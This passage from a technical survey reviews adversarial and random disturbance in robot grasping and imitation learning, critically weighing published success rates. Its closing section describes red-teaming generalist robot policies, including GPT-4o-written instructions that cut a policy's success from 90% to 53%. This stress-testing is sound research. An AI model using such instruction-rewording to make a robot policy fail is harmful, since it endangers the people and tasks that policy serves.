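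The researchers ran it on 22 objects from YCB, a standard set of household items, using only objects that the planner could already hold in at least 25% of tries. On average, success on the worst shape was 76.3% lower than on the original. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. When they limited the average distance the handles could move, the drop was still 58.3%.

Taking the lowest of about 100 success rates exaggerates the damage. Suppose the planner's true success rate is 50% on the original and on every new shape. With 64 tries per shape, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the lowest of 100 would typically be around 34%. That would be a relative drop of 31%, even though none of the new shapes was harder to grasp. The exaggeration is greater for objects that the planner seldom held in their original shape.

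Random deformation was also nearly as damaging as the full search:

| How the program chose and moved the handles | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| Random handles, random movements | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o's handles, random movements | 65.1% |
| Random handles, search | 68.4% |
| All possible handles, search | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o's handles, search | 76.3% |

The search and the choice of handles together added 13 points. The rest came from deforming the object many times and keeping the worst result. Some of that is chance, but the planner also seems sensitive to fairly ordinary changes in shape.

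The trials on a real robot are better evidence of this because they used new tries on shapes the search had already chosen. Goel and colleagues printed a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, each in its original form and one altered form, and tested each print 20 times. Success fell from 80% to 30% on the bottle and from 90% to 35% on the screwdriver. Drops that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 tries per print. But they printed only two of the 22 objects, so the average drop across all 22 on a real robot is unknown.

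It is also unclear whether a better planner could have held the altered objects. The search would score best by finding a shape that no gripper could hold, much as the adversary in the highway example learned to block the lane. Keeping the shape realistic makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out. The most useful cases for training are those where the policy often fails but success is possible. To show that the altered bottle was one of these, the researchers would have had to find a grasp that holds it.

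### Retraining on the shapes that caused failures

Goel and colleagues did show that failures could be overcome in a different task, in which a robot pushes a USB plug it already holds into a socket. The altered shapes make the plug turn in the grip or meet the socket badly. For each of two altered shapes, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the policy on that shape and the original plug. They also fine-tuned a second kind of policy, which receives a 3D scan of the scene, on five altered plugs together.

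| Altered plug and setting | Success before | Success after | Original plug: before | Original plug: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1, simulation | 25.0% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| Shape 2, simulation | 45.0% | 93.8% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Five shapes, policy with 3D scan, simulation | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |
| Shape 1, real robot | 22.5% | 90.0% | 90% | 85.0% |
| Shape 2, real robot | 55.0% | 82.5% | 90% | 95.0% |

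A policy can learn to cope with a shape that used to make it fail. The gains are large, and they carried over to the real robot without further training there. The robot made 40 tries with each altered plug, and its successes with the first one rose from 9 to 36.

In simulation, retraining on the first shape seems to have reduced success on the original plug, although Goel and colleagues say that retraining did not do this. Success fell from 96% to 87.5%, and with 128 tries in each condition, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The 5-point fall on the real robot could easily be chance. The other retrained policies did as well on the original plug as before, so retraining does not always reduce success.

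All of this retraining was for insertion. Goel and colleagues attacked the grasp planner but never retrained it. Unlike the 2016 results, theirs therefore don't provide evidence that training against an adversary makes a robot better at grasping.

### Other shapes

The insertion results also do not show whether the policy learned anything beyond the shapes it trained on. Goel and colleagues did not test either plug's policy on the other plug, and they tested the policy with the 3D scan on the same five shapes it was trained on. They also did not repeat the search on a retrained policy, which would have shown whether new failures were still as easy to find as they were with the four-legged robot of 2024.

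There is some reason to expect the benefit to extend to other plugs. The policy trained on single shapes receives the positions of the arm, the gripper and the target, but no description of the plug. It can tell the altered plug from the original only by how the arm moves once the plug touches the socket. Retraining may therefore have taught it a more forgiving way to insert any plug, or just a movement that happens to suit those two. Testing the policy on a few unfamiliar plugs would have shown which.

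Training on many varied shapes helps robots grasp new objects, even when nobody has chosen the shapes to cause failures. In *Learning Robust Real-World Dexterous Grasping Policies via Implicit Shape Augmentation*, Chen, Van Wyk and colleagues (2022) started with 200 human demonstrations on 20 objects. A program randomly deformed the objects, moved each grasp to the matching place on the new shape, and adjusted it slightly until the simulated hand could hold the object. Compared with training on the original shapes alone, this raised success from 56% to 74% on cans, bottles, mugs and bowls that the policy had not seen, and from 51% to 70% on scans of other everyday objects. Success on resized YCB objects stayed at 74%. The extra shapes helped where the new objects differed most from the original 20. These were lifting tests in simulation, so they don't show whether the grasps became firmer.

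The training shapes don't have to resemble real objects. Josh Tobin and colleagues, in *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), trained a planner entirely on randomly generated objects. It succeeded on more than 90% of unfamiliar YCB objects, and training on a million random objects worked about as well as training on a million realistic ones.

Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys*, needed far fewer. They built 250 toys by sticking together balls, blocks, cylinders and rings at random, and collected 1,500 demonstrations of a real robot arm grasping them. The resulting policy succeeded in 67% of its attempts to pick up 64 unfamiliar YCB objects. In simulation, it succeeded 76% of the time on the objects most similar to a training toy and 82% on the least similar, a difference well within the margin of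 error. Fifteen toys were enough with plenty of demonstrations.

That result is encouraging for retraining on a few hard-to-grasp shapes, but the policy's design mattered as much as the toys. Niu and colleagues restricted its visual input to the parts of the image that showed the object. In simulation, this policy succeeded in 80% of tries, against 52% for the best version without the restriction. OpenVLA-OFT, a much larger VLA, fell from 36% success on YCB objects after 500 demonstrations with the same toys to 13% after 2,500. Niu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the model fitted the training examples too closely to handle new ones. Another VLA, π0-FAST, improved from 62% to 77% on the real robot after fine-tuning on the toys, though part of that gain probably came from adapting to the laboratory's camera and lighting.

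None of these experiments compares training on hostile shapes with training on random ones. Morrison and colleagues left training on their evolved shapes to future work, and Wang, Han and colleagues left defences against theirs. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a grasp planner on shapes found by a search and another on the same number of random deformations, then test both on lifting and shaking objects that neither had seen. In the attacks on Contact-GraspNet, random deformation caused most of the drop in performance, so the hostile shapes might have only a small advantage.

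## 2025: random pushes, and an opponent inside the grasp planner

As with shapes, random forces might teach a robot most of what an opponent could about holding on. They are easy to produce, because nobody has to train a second network or keep two learners evenly matched. In 2025, researchers tried both random forces and an opponent with many-fingered hands, which can hold an object in far more ways than the two-fingered grippers of the earlier experiments. The Allegro hand, for example, has four fingers and 16 joints, and many of its grasps touch an object without securing it.

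### Slippery objects and weak motors

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dexterous Grasping of General Objects*, trained an Allegro hand on a robot arm entirely in simulation, using 35 objects. They first trained a teacher policy that receives the object's full shape and the contact forces on every part of the fingers. They then trained a student policy that receives only what a real robot would have, the view from one depth camera and noisy readings of the joint angles. The student first copies the teacher, then gradually moves to trial and error. It has no touch sensors, so it estimates contacts from its joints, since a finger that stops short of the position its motor is driving it to has probably been blocked by something.

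During the student's training, the simulator varied the friction coefficient between 0.5 and 0.9 and added errors to the measured positions. It also varied the motors' gains, which determine how hard a motor pushes when a finger is a given distance from its target. The main gain of the finger motors varied by 10% either way. The friction available from the same finger positions could therefore range from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 units to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 units, so a grip that succeeds throughout this range has to hold at less than half of its best strength. The simulator applied no outside pushes, but the variation would still expose grips that were only just strong enough, much as the weakened gripper did in 2016.

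The finished policy picked up 512 unfamiliar real objects in 94.6% of tries. To test its resistance to pushes, the researchers used another 30 objects in five positions each. In simulation, they applied a force of 2.5 newtons in a random direction at a random point on the held object. On the real robot, they placed a 250-gram weight at a random spot on the object, which exerts about the same force but always downwards. They compared the policy with DexGraspNet, a method that calculates a grasp from a complete 3D model of the object.

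| Method and setting | No added force | 2.5 N force |
|---|---|---|
| DexGraspNet, simulation | 66.7% | 55.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| DexGraspNet, real robot | 60.7% | 48.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, real robot | 92.0% | 84.0% |

Each percentage comes from 150 tries. On the real robot, the weight reduced the new policy's successes from 138 to 126 and DexGraspNet's from 91 to 72. The new policy lifted more objects and lost a smaller share of them.

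Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to the randomised friction and gains, and to the policy's ability to adjust its grip five times a second. Their comparison with DexGraspNet can't separate the two, because DexGraspNet holds a fixed pose and has neither. They also retrained the policy without various parts of their method, but never without the randomisation, so its contribution is unknown.

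### A force that drifts

Other researchers pushed on the object directly. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2025), which compared two designs of robot hand, applied random forces of up to 5 newtons to a simulated ball in the hand and changed them every second. Atar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools*, used forces that change gradually. Their robot hand holds a tool such as a pair of pliers or a stapler and has to open and close it without letting it slip. At each step t of the simulation, the force on the hand and tool is

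F(t) = clip(F(t − 1) + ΔF(t), F_min, F_max)

ΔF is a small random change, and "clip" means that a force beyond either limit is set to that limit. The torque follows the same rule, so both are bounded random walks. The researchers gradually increased the size of the disturbances during training.

The drift matters because new random forces at every step would largely cancel out. Suppose the limits are 2 newtons either way and the simulation runs at 40 steps a second. A new force along one axis would typically be about 1.2 newtons, but the average over a second would be only about 0.2. If the force instead changes by at most 0.1 newtons per step, it typically shifts by less than 0.4 newtons over a second, so a force that has built up to 1.2 keeps pushing in much the same direction. The hand then has to resist a sustained load, such as the tool's weight after the wrist has turned.

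In simulation, the policy trained with drifting forces let the tool move less under disturbance than the one trained without them, and its fingers settled into more secure positions. Atar and colleagues plot the difference but do not give success rates for the two policies. They also did not compare drifting forces with fresh ones, so the advantage of the drift itself is plausible but untested.

In about ten tries per tool on the real hand, the policy trained in simulation succeeded every time with tongs, a stapler and a laparoscopic tool, but only 20% of the time with a surgical clamp and 30% with pliers. The researchers then added a module that corrects the hand's movements using touch sensors and motor forces, and trained it on fewer than 50 successful real runs. Success rose to 100% with all five tools. A comparison policy without touch or force readings reached 90% with the clamp and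 70% with the pliers. Random forces in simulation had evidently not prepared the hand for everything in a real tool, possibly because the simulator does not fully reproduce the friction and play in the tool's joint.

### An opponent that looks for a way out

Chen and colleagues published their two-player planner in November 2025. One player controls the hand and the other controls the object. The object's player tries to free the object from the hand with a small movement, and the hand's player tries to make any such movement impossible.

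Let x describe the position of the hand and all its joints, and let δ be a small movement of the object, with three numbers for the shift and three for the turn. The function φ is negative if the object and the hand would overlap, and zero or positive otherwise. A grasp is firm if

φ(x, 0) ≥ 0, and φ(x, δ) < 0 for every small δ other than zero

This means the object does not overlap with the hand where it is, but would if it moved at all. The limit on the size of δ prevents the program from treating half a turn of a symmetrical can as an escape.

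Nobody can check every possible movement one by one, so the players answer each other in turn:

1. The hand's player brings the fingertips to the object's surface. It must avoid collisions and block the last escape that the other player found.
2. The object's player searches for the largest small movement that does not run into the hand.
3. The program repeats these steps up to ten times, and stops early if the remaining escape is close to zero or no longer changing.

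Suppose two fingers stand on either side of a box, with a gap of 2 mm. The player controlling the object slides the box across the gap, and the player controlling the hand closes the gap. The first player then slides the box forwards between the fingers, so the second has to move another finger to the front of the box.

The condition ignores friction, which makes it similar to form closure. The two-fingered pinch from the earlier examples would fail it however hard the fingers pressed, because the box could still slide along them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is often stricter than necessary. A hand may be unable to enclose a hammer or a large box that it could hold using friction. The players can then repeat the same moves, as in the earlier hammer example, with the object moving left and right and the hand never blocking both sides.

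The program uses this opponent to search for a good grasp, starting from scratch with each object, and produces a set of joint angles. No network learns from the contest, whereas in 2016 a robot learned from labels provided by the snatching arm. On a laptop, planning took an average of 0.26 seconds for a three-fingered Barrett hand, 0.78 for the Allegro hand and 1.04 for the five-fingered ShadowHand.

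### What the game added

In simulation, Chen and colleagues tested the planner on 58 objects, with 100 tries per object for each hand. After the hand closed, the simulator pushed the object in six directions for one second each. A grasp counted as a success if the object ended up less than 2 cm from where it started. The pushes were gentle, with the force set to half the object's mass. In standard units, that means 0.5 newtons for a 1 kg object, or about a twentieth of its weight.

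The table compares the planner with a version that has no opponent and with D(R,O), a neural network trained on examples to propose grasps. Several figures come from adding or subtracting the differences Chen and colleagues report.

| Hand | With the game | Without the game | D(R,O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, three fingers | 76.6% | 69% or 75% | 78.9% |
| Allegro, four fingers | 75.7% | 35.0% | 70.5% |
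| ShadowHand, five fingers | 75.0% | 40.7% | 55.4% |
| Average | 75.8% | 48.4% or 50.2% | 68.3% |

Some entries are uncertain because the paper gives two values for the average gain from the game, 27.40% in the abstract and 25.56% in the results. Other subtractions in the results show that both figures are percentage points. The game raised the number of successes by more than half. Nearly all the gain came from the two hands with more fingers.

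The version without the game is a weak comparison because removing the opponent also removes the only requirement that the fingers confine the object. The remaining program brings the fingertips to the surface while avoiding collisions and impossible joint positions, so it is not surprising that many of its grasps failed. The result shows that a planner needs some condition for holding the object, but not that it needs an opponent. A planner that checked each grasp against a few hundred random movements might do as well, but Chen and colleagues did not try one.

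D(R,O) is a better comparison, and it had already trained on 48 of the 58 objects. The game scored 20 points higher than D(R,O) on the ShadowHand and 5 higher on the Allegro, but 2 lower on the Barrett hand. On the ShadowHand, the researchers also increased the force to as much as 15 times its original size, and the game outperformed the version without an opponent at every force level.

On real hands, the planner succeeded in 87.5% of tries with a LeapHand and 85.0% with a ShadowHand, using four objects and ten tries per object. To succeed, the hand only had to hold the object for three seconds, and nobody pushed or pulled it. The researchers did not test another planner on the same objects, so the evidence that the opponent makes grasps firmer comes entirely from simulation.

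### Random and learned disturbance at the same training cost

No published study appears to have compared learned, random and no disturbance when training a robot hand or gripper for the same amount of training. The two-arm simulation of Jian and colleagues had no version trained with random movements. Neither did *GraspARL* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), in which the opponent moves a plate carrying the object to try to keep it away from the gripper. A robot trained against this opponent was better at catching objects on unfamiliar paths than one trained on straight lines, waves and circles. This is evidence that more varied training helps, but the robot might have learned as much from random paths, and the opponent made the object difficult to reach rather than difficult to hold.

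In Duan and colleagues' 2019 experiment, a robot that trained alone lifted the bottle in 14% of tries and still held it after a random pull in 4%. After training against the simulated adversary, the rates were 60% and 38%, close to the 67% and 40% after training against people. The simulated adversary had little time to learn which pulls worked, so many of its pulls were probably not much better than random. On an object shaped like half a nut, all three kinds of training gave nearly the same result, because the robot could find a firm grip without help.

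Random pushes should help least when a grip has one rare weakness. Suppose a grip fails only when a push comes within 30 degrees of a certain direction. If the pushes are forces in random directions, about one in 15 will break it. If they are random wrenches, which have six numbers instead of three, only about one in 170 will. Atar and colleagues ran 8,192 simulations at once, so about 48 would meet such a wrench at any moment. Training would therefore include many examples of the failure, but they would reduce the average success rate by only 0.6%. Training on that average would do little to correct the grip, especially if the correction makes ordinary lifting slightly worse. An opponent that finds the weak direction can make the grip fail every time.

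OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) used a method between random pushes and a trained adversary. Neural networks with random weights disturbed the hand's movements and the cube. The disturbances depended on the situation, but the networks were not trained toward any goal. The team considered a trained adversary stronger but expected random networks to provide more variety.

Legged robots provide the clearest comparison. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) started with policies for three simulated robots that had learned to walk or run from recorded data. They fine-tuned copies of these policies for a million steps with no disturbances, random disturbances, or harmful disturbances found by a search program. Each disturbance made the joints respond too strongly or too weakly,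 by up to 30% for two of the robots and 50% for the third. The table gives scores averaged over the three robots, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert one.

| Disturbance in fine-tuning | Test without disturbance | Random disturbance | Harmful disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | 85 | 30 |
| Random | 110 | 94 | 55 |
| Harmful | 101 | 88 | 77 |

Random disturbance gave the best results in the first two tests and about half of the possible gain in the third. In each test, the same kind of fine-tuning came first for all three robots, although some of the gaps were small and each result comes from only five training runs. This fits the argument about rare weaknesses, since random disturbance improved performance under ordinary conditions but much less in the worst case. The methods also did not use quite the same amount of computation, because the search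 for harmful disturbances came on top of the million steps.

Another experiment in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* supports the same conclusion. A four-legged robot trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger pushes than one trained without them, but a learned adversary limited to the same force still made it fall. *Keep on Going* (2025), however, found no such trade-off in humanoid robots. When the range of disturbances in training was the same, the adversarially trained policy did better than the randomly trained one, whether or not the test included disturbances.

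Lee and Lee gave every method 100,000 steps and found that a learned opponent did not always do better than random forces. On the double pole, their own restrained adversary beat random forces, but RARL did worse than random forces under steady pushes of up to 2 units and better only at 4. On the single pole, training with random forces was worse than ordinary training. For the worst combination of altered weights, the cost was 39 after training with random forces, 19 after ordinary training and 17 after training against the restrained adversary.

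The RARL protagonist also had fewer chances to learn in the same number of steps. The two players take turns learning, so the protagonist learned in only about half of the episodes, while the policy trained with random forces could learn in all of them.

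## 2025: people who disturb the scene while a robot is being taught

Lee and Lee's policies, like most trained against an adversary, learned from a score for their own attempts. In imitation learning, a robot instead copies a person, who steers it through a task many times. A network learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) added a second person who interferes while the first one steers. The robot learns from how the first person responds to the interference, whereas in the 2019 keyboard study it learned from whether a person could pull the object away.

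Robots taught this way did far better than robots taught without interference. But the second person also spread the objects over a much larger part of the table, and that alone may explain much of the gain.

### Why a robot needs to see mistakes corrected

A skilled operator rarely goes off course, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of how to correct an error. Suppose a gripper takes 20 steps to reach a cup and its policy steers it 2 mm too far left at each step. A policy that never learned to correct an offset leaves the gripper 40 mm from the cup, while one that learned to undo half of any offset at each step leaves it about 4 mm away. The robot's own errors take it into situations that its training data did not include, a problem researchers call covariate shift.

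One remedy, DAgger, lets the partly trained robot act while a person supplies the right command for each situation it gets into. This is tedious for the person, and the robot may do something dangerous while it learns. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) leaves the person in control and adds random noise to the person's commands. The noise pushes the arm slightly off course, the person steers it back, and the recording includes the recovery. The robot learns to copy the person's commands without the noise.

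The noise should resemble the errors that the robot will make later. After a first batch of demonstrations, Laskey and colleagues train a policy and compare its command u_robot with the person's command u_person at each recorded moment. They then set the covariance of the noise, which describes its size in each direction, to

Σ = c × average of (u_robot − u_person)(u_robot − u_person)ᵀ

The noise is therefore largest in the directions where the robot errs most. The factor c allows for the larger errors the robot will make once it leaves the person's path. If its commands typically differ from the person's by 2 mm, c = 3 gives noise of about 3.5 mm and c = 6 gives 4.9 mm.

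Four people with robotics experience used the method to teach a robot to push boxes and bottles aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each gave ten demonstrations without noise, then 30 more under each of three conditions. The resulting policies succeeded in 49% of tests without noise, 79% with c = 3 and 72% with c = 6. The larger noise may have been too much for the people to handle. A test counted as a success once the robot identified the bottle and cleared a path to it, so the experiment measured reaching, not how firmly the robot grasped.

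Laskey and colleagues also worked out that noise should not help a robot that can copy the person perfectly and has enough data to do so, because such a robot makes no errors to correct. Few robots meet both conditions in practice.

### Two people and one robot

Huang and colleagues made the disturbances larger and let a person choose them. One operator steers the robot while a second watches the gripper. Until the gripper comes within 15 cm of the object, the second operator can move the object anywhere on the table. Once the gripper is that close, the second operator pushes or turns the object, so the first has to find another grasp. After the robot has picked the object up, the second operator may move the container it is meant for, or change which plate the instruction names.

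The second operator disturbs the object mainly before the gripper closes on it and does not try to snatch it away. The first operator therefore demonstrates how to aim again, and rarely how to hold on. The method would not teach the robot to prefer a 35-newton grip over one that barely lifts the object.

The training signal also differs from the one used in 2016. Each recorded moment contains the camera images, the instruction and the first operator's action, and the network learns to predict the action from the images and instruction. No label records whether the disturbance succeeded, and the second operator is not rewarded for causing a failure. When the first operator misses a grasp and tries again, the second try also becomes training data. Huang and colleagues think this is one reason their robot could notice that its gripper had closed on nothing and try again.

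They collected two sets of demonstrations of a robot picking up fruit and putting it on a plate:

| | Ordinary | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 120 | 80 |
| Recorded frames | 90,000 | 96,000 |
| Recording time for each | 25 s | 40 s |
| Labelling time for each | 10 s | 15 s |
| Table heights | One | Several |

Huang and colleagues calculate that the two methods take about the same time per frame, 46.7 milliseconds for ordinary demonstrations and 45.8 for disturbed ones, but this leaves out the second operator's time. Counting both people during recording, the disturbed set took about 127 minutes of work and the ordinary set 70. The researchers acknowledge the extra labour but point out that the second operator needs less skill and only has to act occasionally.

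They fine-tuned a copy of π0, an open-source VLA, on each set and tested each copy ten times per task. When a person moved the fruit or the plate during the test, the copy trained on disturbed demonstrations had an average success rate of 0.88, and the copy trained on ordinary demonstrations had 0.0. They also fine-tuned another copy on only a fifth of the disturbed set, about 16 demonstrations. It averaged 0.65 over tests with and without disturbances, compared with 0.24 for the copy trained on all 120 ordinary demonstrations.

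The first two figures each come from 60 tries, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.0 can't be luck, but its cause is much less certain.

### Fruit in the middle of the table

The ordinary demonstrations all used one table height and kept the fruit near the centre, while the disturbed ones covered several heights and the whole table. Huang and colleagues also tested both models with nothing moving. For those tests, the results table gives the average of each model's scores for picking up fruit, placing it, and placing a kiwi, which neither model had practised.

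| Table height | Position of the fruit | Ordinary | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Centre | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Standard | Anywhere | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Second height | Centre | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Second height | Anywhere | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Near the limit of the robot's reach | Centre | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Near the limit of the robot's reach | Anywhere | 0.00 | 0.77 |

The two models did almost equally well with the fruit in the centre at the standard height, where both had training data. When the fruit was away from the centre, the ordinary model failed every time, even though nobody touched the fruit.

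The tests with moving fruit and plates used the whole table. The ordinary model already scored zero there when nothing moved, so its 0.0 doesn't show how well it copes with disturbance. Its average of 0.24 has the same explanation. Half of that average comes from tests with disturbances, and half of the remainder from tests with fruit away from the centre. The model scored about 0.95 in the remaining quarter, which its demonstrations covered, and zero in the rest, which averages to 0.24.

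The kiwi results are similar. Huang and colleagues say the disturbed data helped the model combine a familiar action with a new instruction. But when the fruit was in the centre, both models placed the kiwi every time at the first two heights and never at the third. The disturbed data helped with the kiwi only where the ordinary data had no examples of any fruit.

There is still good reason to expect recoveries to teach something that a wider choice of starting positions would not. π0 reacts only to the current images and has no memory of the fruit being moved. Just after a disturbance, those images show the gripper low over an empty patch of table, with the fruit several centimetres away. Demonstrations that start with the arm in its usual place almost never include that view, wherever the fruit is. The model trained on disturbed data fell only from a perfect score to 0.88 when things moved.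 But the test disturbances resembled the ones in its training, and no model was trained on the same positions without disturbances, so it is unclear how much the disturbances in training helped.

The missing experiment would be easy to run because it needs no second person. An operator would record 90,000 ordinary frames with the fruit placed all over the table and at every height.

Disturbance can also make the data harder to learn from. Huang and colleagues first tried their method on ACT, a smaller policy, to pick up a transparent cup. They describe the policy as more robust but give no success rates. When the height of the cup varied, the gripper moved back and forth instead of settling on a grasp. They attribute this partly to the depth being hard to judge and partly to a small network being unable to fit so many situations with such inconsistent actions.

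### The same problem in simulation

*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) automated the second operator. In its simulator, a program moves the object by 2 to 20 cm along each axis and turns it to a random angle just as the gripper arrives. A planner then works out a new approach. This can happen up to three times in one demonstration. The team trained π0 on the simulated demonstrations and 35 human ones to move a plug from a deep bin into a neighbouring one.

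When a person suddenly moved the plug during tests on the real robot, the policy succeeded at its first attempt in 60% of 20 tries. A policy trained with undisturbed simulated data succeeded in 25%, and chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. Dong and colleagues show that coverage again differed between the two. The undisturbed data had the plug mostly near the centre of the workspace, while the disturbances spread it across the whole area and over a fuller range of angles. Spreading the plug out from the start would have taken no extra effort in a simulator.

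They also don't report how the policy trained on undisturbed data did when the plug was left alone. The policy trained on disturbed data scored 65% in that test, so moving the plug lowered its score by only 5 points. Without the same figure for the undisturbed-data policy, the 35-point gap could just as easily mean that this policy was weaker overall as that it handled disturbances badly. In an earlier comparison without human demonstrations, training on disturbed data raised first-attempt success from 45% to 60% when nothing moved.

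### Moving the arm instead of the object

Pushing an object across a table puts the gripper off target and also changes the object's position. Moving the arm puts the gripper off target without moving the object, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

*SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to doing so. Its robot takes over a retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside during surgery, from a surgeon's hand. All the demonstrations came from a simulator, where a program planned 500 approaches to 500 retractor positions. To create recoveries, the program interrupted an approach during the first half of the reach, shifted the arm by 3 to 8 cm, turned it by 8 to 25 degrees and planned a new path. The data included only the motion after the shift. The researchers trained every version of the policy for the same number of steps, then tested each on a real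 robot with a model abdomen and 50 retractor positions. A trial counted as "held" if the tissue stayed in place after the surgeon let go.

| Retractor positions in training | Recoveries | Grasped, simulation | Grasped, real robot | Held, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| 500 | None | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| 250 | 500 | 82% | 58% | 18% |

The first two policies trained on the same retractor positions, so a wider spread of positions can't explain the difference. Recoveries raised the grasp rate by 12 percentage points and more than doubled the share of trials in which the tissue stayed in place. In 17 trials, both policies grasped the retractor but only the one trained with recoveries kept the tissue in place; the reverse happened in one trial. Wang and colleagues suggest that practice correcting the approach leaves the gripper better aligned when it closes,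 so it shifts the instrument less.

The range of object positions also mattered. The policy trained with 500 positions and no recoveries grasped the retractor more often than the one trained with 250 positions and 500 recoveries, even though it learned from 500 demonstrations rather than 750. The 20-point gap on the real robot would occur by chance about 4% of the time, without correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, and it did not appear in simulation. If the gap is real, a laboratory that can do only one of the two should vary the object's position rather than add disturbances.

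Some of the benefit may come from variety of any kind, because the recoveries also gave the first policy about two and a half times as many different frames to learn from. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on 1,000 additional ordinary approaches to the same 500 positions to test this. A program chose the shifts at random, so the result supports showing recoveries to a robot but gives no reason to think that an opponent has to cause them.

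### A helper that makes useful mistakes

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, compared random disturbances with learned ones. As in DART, a person steers the arm and a program alters the commands. Here the program is a second policy that trains while the person works. If the person's command is a, the robot carries out

a + α × Δ

where Δ is the policy's change and α limits its size. The change stays the same for half a second so that the person has time to respond.

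The policy that causes the disturbance is trained to help the person, with a reward for finishing the task quickly. A robot later trained on the data may have the same goal. At first the policy performs badly and pushes the arm off course, much as a poorly trained robot would, and the person corrects it. As it improves, its changes become smaller and the person succeeds more often than without it. An adversary would instead keep trying to make the person fail.

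Three operators collected data for three tasks on a real robot: pushing a USB-C cable through a tight hole, balancing two cubes on a third, and pulling a key off a keyboard. They repeated the collection nine times for the cubes and five times for each of the other tasks, and each resulting policy was tested 20 times. Li and colleagues trained one policy by copying alone and another by adding reinforcement learning on the recorded data. In the latter, a second network chose the best of four movements that the copying policy proposed.

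| Task and training | Unaltered commands | Random changes | Learned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, copying | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable, with reinforcement learning | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| Cubes, copying | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Cubes, with reinforcement learning | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Key, copying | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Key, with reinforcement learning | 81% | 67% | 84% |

This is stronger evidence than most in this area because it includes repeated data collection by several people. The changes act on the arm, so they don't scatter the objects over the table. On the cable and the cubes, learned changes beat unaltered commands by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Their lead over random changes exceeds twice the standard error only for the cubes with reinforcement learning. On the key, the differences between the three methods are too small to distinguish from chance.

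The timing of the person's corrections may explain the result with the cubes. Nearly all failures in that task occur when the robot sets the two cubes down and lets go. With learned changes, most of the corrections came at that point. With random changes, many came after the release, when the arm was backing away and precision hardly mattered.

But the learned changes also helped the operators succeed more often, so better demonstrations may account for part of the gain. The random changes were a weaker baseline than DART would have been. Li and colleagues gave them a fixed limit, 1.5 mm per step for the cable and the cubes, instead of fitting them to the robot's errors as Laskey and colleagues had done.

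How much recovery demonstrations help depends on how the robot learns from them. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), a policy trained by simply mixing human recovery demonstrations into its data recovered from failures 71% of the time on average. A method that marked the correction in each recording, and trained the policy to predict what the correction was for, reached 85% with the same data. When that method applied its recovery information at every moment instead of only when something had gone wrong, success from ordinary starting positions fell from 80% to 70%.

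### Disturbed demonstrations as standard practice

Companies and laboratories adopted the method before anyone had established how much the disturbance contributes. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), a post about building a vision-language-action model, recommends a second, adversarial operator as a better way to collect data, but gives no new figures to support this. It also warns that changes in lighting or object placement can shift a model's score by more than the improvement being tested.

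Huang and colleagues had promised a large public dataset. In June 2025, AgiBot (2025), the robot maker where several of them worked, released demonstrations for a competition and said it had collected them with the adversarial method. The release contains hundreds of demonstrations for each of ten tasks, such as stamping a seal and making a sandwich. It doesn't list a matching set of undisturbed demonstrations, so it can't settle the question of coverage.

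In a fifth of the demonstrations for *UniTacVLA* (2026), a VLA that also uses touch, a person disturbed the scene. In the insertion tasks, the slot turned while the robot was inserting the object. This is closer to the grasping games than moving a piece of fruit is, because the robot is already holding something when the disturbance happens.

In September 2026, AGIBOT (2026) released 11,430 recordings of real robots doing 14 household and industrial tasks, such as plugging in network cables and unlocking doors. The recordings include people demonstrating a task, policies working alone, and people taking over from a policy. The labels mark 26,493 stretches with a disturbance, 5,795 with an error and 10,684 in which a person intervened. Unlike the fruit demonstrations, the data include 1,369 complete failures by policies, so a robot could learn what to avoid as well as what to copy. Researchers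 could also use the labels to train one policy on disturbed stretches and another on undisturbed ones, with the objects in similar places in both sets.

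## 2025 and 2026: red-teaming of generalist robot policies

The second operator in the 2025 demonstrations interfered while someone was still teaching the robot. Red-teaming usually starts after a policy has been trained, and engineers can use the failures to train the policy further.

Since a VLA acts on images and an instruction, a search for its failures can vary the wording of the instruction, the look of the scene, the arrangement of the objects or the hazards among them. Goel and colleagues varied the shape of the objects. Any change has to leave the task possible and the instruction accurate. If a robot is told to pick up the bowl next to the plate, moving that bowl to the far end of the table makes the instruction inaccurate, and a failure no longer shows a flaw in the policy.

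In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), Karnik, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new instructions for tasks a robot policy already knew. With these instructions, the policy's success rate on a simulated benchmark fell from 90% to 53%.

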